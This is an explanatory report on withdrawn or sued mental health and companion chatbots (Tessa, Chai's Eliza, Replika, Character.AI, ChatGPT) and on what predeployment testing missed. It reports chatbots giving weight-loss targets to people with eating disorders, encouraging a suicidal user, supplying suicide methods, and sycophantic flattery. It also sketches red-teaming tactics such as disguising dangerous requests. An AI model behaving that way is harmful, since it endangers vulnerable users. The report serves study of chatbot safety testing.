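# Mental health and companion chatbots that were withdrawn or sued, and what testing before release missed

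## How these chatbots are built, tested and withdrawn

A chatbot is a program that simulates human conversation by replying to a user's messages. Chatbots have existed for about 60 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), but recent advances in artificial intelligence have made them far more adaptive. Many people now use them for emotional support, for company or in a crisis. Since 2023, the operators of several such chatbots have switched them off or restricted them after harmful outputs. Families and state governments have sued some of the companies, and one company has filed for bankruptcy.

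Nobody knows exactly how many people use chatbots for mental health support. Bodner, Lim and colleagues reviewed surveys and company data from 2024 to April 2026 in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (2026) and estimated that about 27% of AI users do. Published estimates range from 3% to 70%, partly because they count different things. At the low end, an Anthropic study counted conversations rather than people and found that 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional. Surveys that verified who was answering averaged 19%, compared with 36% for the rest, and Bodner, Lim and colleagues warn that automated accounts may produce a large share of the answers in unverified online polls. The 19% figure is probably safer, and it is close to the 16% of US adults that the health research organisation KFF found in early 2026.

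Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told no one, so other people may not know if a conversation goes wrong. The advice seemed at least somewhat helpful to 92% of them, though the researchers caution that this may reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when what it says is false or harmful.

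### Four kinds of chatbot

A scripted chatbot can only send replies that someone wrote in advance, chosen by rules. A generative chatbot uses a language model to write each reply during the conversation, so no one has read it beforehand.

Suppose a student types that she can't sleep because she has an exam in the morning. A scripted chatbot matches the word "sleep" to a stored message and offers her a breathing exercise. A generative chatbot might ask which subject worries her and suggest that she stop revising for the night. She then adds that her mother thinks she should drop the course. The scripted chatbot has no rule for this and offers the breathing exercise again, which is useless but does little damage. The generative chatbot writes a fluent, relevant reply. It may ask a sensible question or agree that she should drop the course, and its answer may be different if she asks again tomorrow.

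Before release, a clinician can read every message in the scripted chatbot but only a sample of what the generative one might say. The scripted chatbot can still do harm if it gives a stock reply to someone who has just said she is in danger.

Generative chatbots fall into three further groups, according to what their makers sell them for. Some are built specifically for psychological support. *Chatbot Safety*, by Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives Ash and Therabot as examples. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are sold for friendship, romance or role-play, not for treatment. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, help with tasks from recipes to computer code, but users also talk to them about their troubles. In a British poll, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health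 support*, 66% of people who had sought mental health support from a chatbot had used a general-purpose one, and 29% had used one made for mental health.

In practice the categories overlap. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, easily found characters on Character.AI that presented themselves as therapists, although the company's terms forbid characters that give medical advice. The label still matters legally, because medical device law depends on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose and users its maker states for it. According to the experts in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, chatbots that aren't offered for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease are not federally regulated in the United States. Most people who seek support from a chatbot are therefore using a product that no medical regulator has examined for that purpose.

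### From model maker to user

Several organisations may be involved in one chatbot. A model maker, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the underlying language model. A vendor uses that model to build the chatbot, and maintains the chatbot afterwards. A deployer, such as a charity or clinic, offers the chatbot to users under its own name. One company can fill all these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

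The model maker can retrain the model, change its default manner or retire a version. The vendor can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, adjust the filters meant to detect signs of danger, switch the product to a different model, or add generated replies to a product that used to be scripted. A deployer usually can't change any of this, but it decides who may use the chatbot, what to promise them and whether to keep the service running. On Character.AI, users also write the characters that other users talk to.

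Contracts and habit mostly determine who finds out when a chatbot's underlying model changes. A vendor that has tied its product to a dated version of the model can test the replacement before switching, but a vendor that always takes the newest version may first learn of a change from complaints. The vendor tells the deployer only what it has agreed to report, and users are often not told.

A test result applies to one particular combination of model, instructions and filters. If any of these changes, a sound test report may no longer describe the chatbot in use. Something similar happened with Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot whose behaviour changed after researchers had tested it. The usual precaution is a regression test, a fixed set of tests that the developer repeats after every change to check that what worked before still works.

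### Kinds of test, from cheap to costly

In this report, predeployment testing means any check of a chatbot's behaviour before the public can use it or before a changed version replaces the old one.

The easiest test to run is the single-message probe. A tester sends one prepared message, such as a statement of suicidal intent, and grades the chatbot's single reply. A program can run thousands of these probes overnight and repeat them after each update, which makes them well suited to regression testing. They test whether a chatbot recognises an explicit statement of danger, but not how it behaves forty messages into a conversation.

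In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output. A red-teamer may disguise a dangerous request as a question on behalf of a friend, or as research for a school presentation. Insel reports that when Slingshot, the company that makes Ash, tested its own product against a competitor's, every chatbot handled direct questions about suicide well, but the differences between them grew when the prompts were subtler. Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

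A multi-turn test assesses a chatbot's replies over a whole conversation. Developers often use a simulated user, which is a language model told to play a person with a given history and level of risk. This lets them run hundreds of long conversations without exposing patients to the chatbot. Human testers can do the same work more slowly. Hengesbach and Winters, who work for two American consumer groups, held open-ended conversations with five therapist characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged the test user from stopping medication abruptly, but two of them later supported coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision. A test of only the first reply would have passed both. Tests with simulated users can't show whether a chatbot makes people better or worse, because no real person is being treated. A simulated user may also write more clearly and predictably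 than a person in distress.

In a supervised pilot, a small number of people use the chatbot while clinicians follow the conversations and can step in. Pilots reveal things the test designers did not anticipate, such as slang, long silences and unintended uses. But they can miss rare harms. If none of *n* participants comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. A pilot of 300 people with no serious harm is therefore compatible with serious harm to one user in a hundred, or 10,000 in a million.

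Randomised trials are the most expensive kind of test. Researchers assign participants by chance to the chatbot or to a comparison, such as a waiting list or another form of help. They record every adverse event, meaning any harm to a participant, whether or not the product caused it. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the chatbot. None of the cheaper tests can show whether a chatbot makes people better or worse on average. But trials take months or years, often exclude the people at highest risk, and can still be too small to detect rare harms. Their results also apply only to the version that participants used.

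Researchers have not agreed on how much of this testing is enough. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the National Academy of Medicine panel that the field has no list of the harms chatbots cause and no standard methods for measuring them. A company that says it tested its chatbot for safety may mean any of the procedures above.

### How a product ends

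An operator can suspend a chatbot while it investigates what went wrong, as the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States did with Tessa in 2023. It can also keep the service running but restrict some users' access. Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, according to *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026).

A rollback restores an earlier version after a faulty update. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in late April 2025, about a week after releasing it. Retirement permanently removes a model version, and any product that depends on it has to switch to another. Some companies withdraw from only one country, for example to avoid its medical device rules. Others shut down the service entirely, as the maker of Woebot did with its app.

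Settlements and bankruptcies go through the courts without producing a verdict. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the family of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, the family dismissed the case "with prejudice" in October 2026, which means that they cannot bring it again, and the court docket does not give the settlement terms. Three days earlier, on 12 October, Character.AI had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure that protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises or sells what it owns. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions significant revenue struggles alongside the lawsuits.

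A settlement or withdrawal is not in itself a finding of fault. Companies settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, as well as the risk of losing, and they withdraw products that lose money.

### Grading the evidence

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from four kinds of statement, which deserve different weight.

| Kind of statement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
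|---|---|---|
| Company's admission | That the company accepts that something happened | Usually, whether it injured anyone |
| Court's ruling | A point of law or, after a trial, the facts | Before a trial, whether the allegations are true |
| Research finding | How a chatbot behaved under stated conditions | How other versions behave, or the same one with real users |
| Allegation in a lawsuit | What the plaintiff intends to prove | Whether it happened |

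Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who’s Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its April 2025 update as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was admitting a problem with the model's manner, but it conceded nothing about any user's death. In May 2025, the best-known ruling, in the case of the 14-year-old, let most of the family's claims go forward. At that stage a judge asks whether the claims would succeed if the allegations were true, and does not decide whether they are.

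Allegations are by far the most common kind of evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of making unfounded safety claims and releasing one model after another with too little safety testing. OpenAI responds that it has built strong age-specific protections and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policy.

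### Why a harmful output does not prove a cause

A transcript can show beyond doubt that a chatbot told a suicidal person something dangerous, but it seldom shows whether the chatbot caused the person's death. That requires evidence that the person would probably have lived without the chatbot.

Insel cites an estimate that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent in conversations with ChatGPT. In a group of that size, some people will die whatever the chatbot does, just as some patients die while in therapy. Insel concludes that the question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. But if a chatbot did raise the risk slightly, the extra deaths would be very hard to distinguish from those that would have happened anyway.

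Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom of an illness that arose independently. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist whom Frances interviewed, expects companies to argue this first, and compares the question to the long dispute over cannabis and psychosis. Users' own accounts don't settle it, because users can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. In the Mental Health UK poll, 9% of those who had used chatbots for support said that doing so had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, while 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis.

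Whether a chatbot caused a death matters much more for liability than for judging predeployment testing. Even when the cause is disputed, one can often tell from a dangerous reply and the test whether testing could have caught it.

According to Moen's survey, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The survey comes from the maker of an app and covers only federal dockets and attorneys general's own websites. Many of the claims against OpenAI are in California's state courts, where the question also seems to be open. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The two recent victories against "Big AI" that Frances mentions were jury verdicts from March 2026 that concerned social media platforms, not chatbots.

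In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one proceeding (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over self-harm, and that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court the number could reach 50 or more. These cases may provide the first real answer on whether courts will treat a language model as a product under strict liability, which does not require a plaintiff to prove carelessness. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

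## Tessa: an eating disorder chatbot changed after it was tested

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, put it on its website in February 2022 and took it down on 30 May 2023, after the chatbot gave weight-loss advice to people who had said they had an eating disorder. Researchers had spent months testing an earlier version and had published both its benefits and its mistakes. The company that ran Tessa then added generated replies to what had been a scripted chatbot, and NEDA says nobody told the organization about the change.

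### A course delivered by text message

Tessa's lessons came from Student Bodies, an online prevention course that uses cognitive behavioural therapy. The course worked better when a person guided users through it, but human guides were too expensive to provide to large numbers of people. The guides spent more than 45 minutes with participants, according to the medical news site MDedge. The researchers hoped that a chatbot could give some of the same encouragement. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the work, and NEDA helped pay for it. X2AI, which later renamed itself Cass, supplied the software.

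*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a course with an introduction and eight conversations, on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments, which Tessa started in a fixed order. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, partly because few research teams could afford to build a generative chatbot. Fitzsimmons-Craft gave another reason in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), where she said she did not think AI was ready for people vulnerable to eating disorders.

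Some of Tessa's behaviour came from X2AI's platform, not the researchers' script. The platform had a crisis module, a module that responded to swearing, and a function that recognised and answered questions. Certain words or symbols, such as a question mark, triggered these features. The platform also had an AI classifier that sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure so that Tessa could reply fittingly.

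This mixture has caused some confusion about whether Tessa was rule-based. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that it never truly was, citing its inappropriate replies as evidence. But a fixed script can also give inappropriate replies when a user writes something its author didn't foresee. According to Fitzsimmons-Craft, people had written every reply in the version her team studied, so the classifier could only choose among them.

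### Reading the transcripts

The researchers first ran a pilot, in which 2,409 people sent Tessa at least one message between September 2019 and May 2020, most of them after seeing it on social media. The team then reviewed the transcripts, marking replies that seemed wrong and rewriting the script. Seven of them divided up the transcripts each month. Over six months they read 52,129 user comments and about 105,000 messages from Tessa, which took at most 60 hours, and held eight one-hour meetings to discuss solutions.

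That is little work for a safety check, but the reviewers read quickly. A reviewer who finished a monthly batch of 4,000 lines in two hours was reading 33 lines a minute. That pace is more reasonable given that much of the text was the same repeated script. However, the reviewers had no scoring guide, and the team did not measure how often two of them would have flagged the same reply.

The researchers still found serious mistakes. Tessa asked users to name a small healthy eating goal, and when one wrote "Don't eat", it told the user to take a moment for a pat on the back. When Tessa asked another user to recall feeling best about their body, the user described being underweight, and Tessa called it "awesome" that they could remember such a moment. The researchers had written warm praise to keep people going, and Tessa gave it regardless of what the user had just typed.

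They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. Tessa would then thank a user who answered "Don't eat" for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording avoided praising the user's plan but did nothing to address it.

The crisis module had the opposite problem. One user wrote that talking negatively about her body was only "hurting myself", and the phrase triggered a question about suicide. She answered no, but the conversation looped for another ten lines. She wrote "I broke the bot" and never came back. The module was triggered nine times in the pilot, too few to show how well it would work in a real emergency. The team left it running in case it caught one, but switched off several trigger words unrelated to the course.

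Some repairs caused new faults. After the team added a reminder message in January 2020, users who tried to unsubscribe kept receiving messages from Tessa. From 10 March, with many changes in place, the reviewers read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only minor errors. Chan and colleagues recommended reviewing transcripts regularly even for a finished chatbot, because any change can introduce a new problem. They published this advice in January 2022, a month before Tessa appeared on NEDA's website.

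### The randomised trial

Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa (352) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months.

The women who used Tessa became less worried about their weight and shape than the women on the waiting list. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation at three and six months (*d* = −0.20 and −0.19), which researchers usually call a small effect. The trial found no difference in the other main risk factor, how far women had absorbed the ideal of thinness, or in depression or anxiety. Overall eating disorder symptoms fell more in the Tessa group at three months, but not at six.

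At three months, the odds of staying free of an eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waiting-list group, and at six months they were 2.13 times as high. This was a secondary outcome, and the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.37 to 4.11 at three months. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who sat on NEDA's board, told MDedge that a comparison with a waiting list does not show whether Tessa works better than other kinds of help.

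There was decent evidence that the scripted version of Tessa modestly helped women who were at risk of an eating disorder but not yet ill. The researchers excluded anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder and gave them information about treatment instead.

### From the upgrade to the shutdown

Fitzsimmons-Craft described NEDA's decision to offer Tessa as "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen". Cass ran the software, and NEDA paid nothing for it.

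Later in 2022, Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Michiel Rauws, the company's founder and chief executive, called this a "systems upgrade" that brought an "enhanced question and answer feature". A language model could now write answers to unexpected questions, whereas in the pilot Tessa had apologized and returned to the script.

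The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who runs the Multi-Service Eating Disorders Association, a Massachusetts charity. Tessa had advised her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and to eat snacks such as fruit when she was hungry between meals, which Ostroff saw as a dieting mentality. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared from Tessa. Rauws says that something similar happened in early 2023, this time with a generated answer, and that Cass dealt with it as soon as NEDA reported it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

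In March 2023 NEDA decided to close its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* gives NEDA's reasons: many callers were in crisis, the volunteers had no crisis training, and some people waited up to 11 days for a reply. The staff learned that they would lose their jobs four days after they formally notified NEDA of their union. They accused NEDA of retaliation, which it denied. On a recorded call, NEDA's board chair told the staff to expect "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. People looking for the helpline now found a chatbot, although NEDA later insisted that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline.

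About a week before the shutdown, NEDA spokesperson Sarah Chase told a Gizmodo reporter that Tessa "can't go off script" (*Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*). When the reporter tried the chatbot, it did not respond to "I hate my body" or "I want to be thin so badly". It asked about suicidal thoughts after the reporter mentioned self-harm. The reporter then asked why it had ignored the earlier messages. The crisis module treated this question as a reassuring answer, so Tessa replied "That is good to hear" and started again from the beginning.

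Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tested Tessa over Memorial Day weekend in late May. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that she asked whether she could lose weight safely without setting off her eating disorder. Tessa said yes, gave her a weekly weight-loss target and told her to cut calories to reach it. In a 35-minute conversation, it also recommended that she track her calories and weigh herself daily, according to screenshots examined for The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023).

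Chase first called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie" on Instagram. Maxwell says Chase deleted the comment after seeing the screenshots. Other people in the field repeated the test and got similar advice, and on 30 May NEDA suspended Tessa. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA conceded that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program".

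That admission covers only what Tessa wrote. The people who publicised the advice were testing the chatbot, and the news reports do not identify any user who became ill because of it.

### What Cass and NEDA disagree about

Cass took about a week to confirm what it had changed. Thompson quoted Rauws as saying, just after the shutdown, that the company was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had produced such content. When The Wall Street Journal asked whether Tessa had an AI component, he replied that some of Cass's chatbots used generative AI but did not say whether Tessa did. He then confirmed to the newspaper that the 2022 upgrade had included Tessa. In KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had read Maxwell's conversation, said she suspected a bug or "a feature turned on" that let Tessa behave like ChatGPT.

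Both sides therefore accept that Tessa had a generative feature by May 2023, but they disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to it. Rauws says the change was part of the contract. Thompson says that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would have refused them, and that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The news reports quote no contract text that would settle this. Rauws and Thompson could both be telling the truth about notice, since a contract can allow a vendor to upgrade its software without announcing each upgrade.

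The other dispute is about Ostroff's screenshots. Rauws says the advice about snacks was "pre-scripted language" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says that her team did not write it and that it was not part of the original programme. These statements are also compatible, because X2AI's platform had always contained material from outside the researchers' script. If Rauws is right, clinicians at NEDA could have found the advice by reading everything Tessa could send.

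NEDA also blamed some of the users. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, Thompson said that traffic had risen by 600% and that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa. Some users may have been, but a chatbot on an eating disorder website has to be able to handle a question about losing weight. Maxwell asked ordinary questions, and the psychologist Alexis Conason, who repeated the test, said in The Daily Dot's *'This robot causes harm'* (2023) that she had asked the kind of questions many of her clients struggle with.

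### Different users from those in the trial

Even the original Tessa would have had different users on NEDA's website from those in the trial. *Results of disseminating an online screen for eating disorders across the U.S.* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Balantekin and colleagues, 2019) covers 71,362 adults who took NEDA's online screening questionnaire over six months in 2017. Of these, 86.3% screened positive for an eating disorder, so most probably already had the illness that Tessa was supposed to prevent. Only 10.2% were at high risk without screening positive, which is the group that the trial enrolled.

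People who fill in a screening questionnaire may not be the same people who open a chatbot, so the proportions could have been different among Tessa's users. But NEDA had good reason to expect that many users would already be ill. It had helped run the questionnaire, and Lauren Smolar, the NEDA vice president who later defended closing the helpline, co-wrote the paper.

Accounts differ on whom NEDA meant Tessa to serve. Before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that Tessa would be available both to people at high risk and to people who screened positive. The Wall Street Journal reported that NEDA offered it to visitors at risk but not to those with eating disorders. Whatever the policy was, Tessa did not turn anyone away during a conversation. When Conason said in her test that she had an eating disorder, Tessa still helped her plan her weight loss.

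The pilot does not fill this gap either. Only 210 of its 2,409 users completed the screening survey, so nobody knows how many of the rest had an eating disorder. Some may have, which would make the pilot's users slightly more like NEDA's visitors than the trial's participants were, but the researchers could not compare Tessa's responses to users with and without an eating disorder.

Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa's weight-loss target could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but was wrong for someone with anorexia. A general filter for harmful content might well let such advice through, so a tester would have to know who was likely to read it to recognize the danger.

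Researchers have since built chatbots for people who are already ill. D'Adamo, Grammer and colleagues, in *Rates and correlates of study enrolment and use of a chatbot*, offered one to people who had screened positive for an eating disorder and were not in treatment, to encourage them to seek care. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, ran a randomised trial of a scripted chatbot with people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft now leads separate trials for people at risk of an eating disorder and people who already have one. A listing on Syfrah describes the first trial, which is for at-risk teenagers and excludes those who already have an eating disorder. Power's *Digital Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes the second, which is for adults with an eating disorder.

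### Complaints without a retest

By the time Maxwell tried Tessa, Cass and NEDA had already received at least one clear warning, and two if Rauws is right about early 2023. By their own accounts, they responded each time by correcting the particular answer. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that when users pointed out flaws, Cass could fix them in less than an hour. That is too little time to find out what else the chatbot might say.

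Ostroff's complaint should have prompted a wider check. Either the advice about snacks was scripted, and Tessa contained text that its designers had not written and did not want, or a language model had written it, and Tessa was no longer the chatbot in the trial. But by then the researchers had no part in Tessa's development, and Thompson says NEDA believed it was still running the original system.

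NEDA's figures made the problem look small. Thompson said Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. She also said the chatbot had given nothing like the weight-loss advice to earlier users, whom she put at 5,289. This appears to conflict with Ostroff's screenshots. Harmful advice may also have gone unreported, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome diet tips and see no reason to complain.

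The 0.1% is also hard to interpret because the 25,000 messages presumably include greetings, scripted lessons and whatever the users typed. Judging the risk would require knowing how many people asked about losing weight and what share of them got a diet plan, and NEDA did not publish either number.

Still, a rate of 0.1% is high enough for transcript review to detect. A reviewer in the pilot read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month. At that weekend's rate, a batch of 4,500 lines would contain four or five unhealthy messages on average. If they were scattered at random, only about 1% of batches would have none. But they would cluster in a few conversations, which makes them easier to miss, and they were probably rarer before hundreds of curious visitors started asking about diets. However, reviewers would have had more than a year of conversations to check. At the pilot's reading speed, reviewing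 all 5,289 users' transcripts would have taken about 130 hours.

### What a short clinical probe would have shown

A specialist could have found the problem much faster by asking the right question. Conason's test took about fifteen minutes. According to YourTango's *A Woman Who Tested An Eating Disorder Helpline's AI Chatbot*, she told Tessa that her doctor wanted her to lose weight, that her therapist had told her not to try because of her eating disorder, and that she wanted Tessa's help. Tessa replied that there were healthy ways to lose weight. When she asked how many calories to cut, Tessa gave her a figure and suggested consulting a dietitian or healthcare provider.

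Rauws cited such disclaimers as a safeguard. The disclaimer did little in Conason's case, because she had just told Tessa her therapist's advice and Tessa had contradicted it. A clinician would have rejected that reply on first reading. Jamie Drago, who works for an eating disorder treatment company, also got a calorie target and told The Daily Dot that NEDA should have blocked weight-loss answers altogether. Maxwell, Conason and Drago all got much the same advice, so the fault was evidently easy to reproduce.

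Before the launch in February 2022, a clinician asking Conason's questions would probably have received one of the scripted apologies and reported that Tessa was unhelpful but safe. The same questions would have caught the fault only after Cass switched on the generative feature, so somebody had to ask them again then. NEDA could not have known to do so if, as it says, Cass never told it about the change.

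The choice of questions mattered too. After the March announcement, Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, asked Tessa questions that callers often asked and got unrelated links. Gizmodo's reporter got no answer to two statements about body image, possibly because they were statements, whereas Maxwell and Conason asked questions. In the pilot, a question mark could trigger the platform's question-answering function. If the generative feature worked the same way, a tester who typed only statements might never have reached it.

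A fifteen-minute probe would have given NEDA enough reason to take Tessa offline and ask Cass what had changed, perhaps months before Maxwell's screenshots forced it to. The probe would not have shown how many users had already received such advice or what they did with it.

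## Replika and Chai: companion apps altered after harm

In early 2023, a Belgian newspaper linked a user's death to the companion app Chai, and an Italian regulator acted against Replika, another companion app, because children could use it. Under pressure from the regulator, Replika's maker, Luka, removed sexual role-play for everyone. Tessa had become dangerous after its vendor added a feature, but many Replika users reacted to the removal of one as if they had lost a partner.

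### The death in Belgium

In late March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on Chai. La Libre reviewed the chat logs. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* describes a father of two young children who had grown increasingly anxious and found comfort in the chatbot. According to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), he came to believe that Eliza and artificial intelligence could solve the climate crisis, and he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him and promised they would live together in paradise.

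His widow told La Libre that he would still be alive without Eliza. That is a bereaved relative's judgment, and his anxiety began before he started talking to the chatbot.

Belga reports that Eliza used GPT-J, an openly available language model. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that Chai had fine-tuned its model, meaning it had trained an existing one further to suit its app. Anyone can download and alter an open model, and its original developers can't check or withdraw every version, so only Chai was in a position to test this one before release.

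Vice's reporters tested it afterwards and received information about suicide methods "with very little prompting". De Standaard, another Belgian newspaper, tried the same technology and concluded that it can encourage suicide, according to the translation in *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. The reporters may not have used the same version as the man, but a single-message probe would probably have revealed a fault they reproduced so easily.

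His belief that Eliza might save the planet in return for his life is harder to test for, because it grew over weeks. Testers would have had to simulate, over many turns, a user becoming attached to the chatbot and losing touch with reality. But he eventually expressed suicidal thoughts, and a filter that recognised them could have interrupted the conversation however it had started.

Chai stayed in business after the case and has kept changing its app. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that cut users' visible chat history to the latest 14 days, and usage limits that people discovered only when they reached them. Users complained about the shortened history because they went back to old conversations to resume them.

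### Italy's order and Luka's response

Replika lets users create a "virtual friend" as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. According to Mondaq's *The Italian Data Protection Authority Blocks AI Chatbot Replika*, the Garante cited risks to minors and vulnerable people, and a breach of the European rules on what companies must tell people about their data. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

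Luka had no means of keeping children off Replika. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. The Italian regulator, quoted in Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*, said there was "no blocking of the app if a user declares that they are underage". A tester could have found this in minutes by opening an account and telling Replika she was twelve.

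Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The Garante's order covered only data from Italy, so Luka itself chose to extend the change to adults elsewhere. Erotic role-play was a feature for paying subscribers, and about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Luka gave no warning of the change, and users said they were "in crisis". Moderators of Replika's Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

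Seven weeks later, on 24 March, Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companion. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Restoring the companions did not clearly address the regulator's concern, because eligibility depended on when people had joined rather than on their age, and the eligible accounts dated from before the stronger age checks.

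The regulatory case continued for at least two more years. The Garante suspended the block on 22 June 2023, according to its later decision, on conditions that included an updated privacy policy and an age gate on every registration page. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine. Its press release of 19 May, *AI*, confirmed the original findings that in February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing and had no age verification, although it said it excluded minors. The Garante also found that the age checks were still deficient in several respects in 2025. The press release mentions a pending appeal. Replika did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

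It is unclear whether Italians can use Replika in 2026. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, writes that the app is still banned in Italy. This seems to conflict with the Garante's suspension of its block in June 2023, unless the Garante has since imposed a new one.

### How a safer version can hurt

Replika users could still talk to their companion after the update, but when subscribers sought the intimacy they had come to expect, it now replied "let's change the subject". Because the refusal came in the companion's own voice, it felt more like rejection by a partner than a decision by a company. Nobody had told users why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some decided that their companion was gone or had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity and argue that it leads people to mourn. Many had used the companion for comfort,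 so they may have had few other people to turn to when they lost it.

The change apparently affected more than erotic role-play. Some free users, who had never had that feature, also reported that their companion's personality had changed.

Surveys by De Freitas and colleagues help explain the strength of the reaction. In one, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. On average, Replika scored higher than a close friend and lower only than a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined losing various things for ever. The mourning they expected to feel averaged 64 on a 100-point scale for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both groups came from fan communities, so they were probably more attached than most users.

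### Measuring the reaction

De Freitas and colleagues studied reactions to the real update using 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software classified each post by tone and emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards. Total posts quadrupled, so the share that was negative rose less steeply, from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no similar rise at the same time in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

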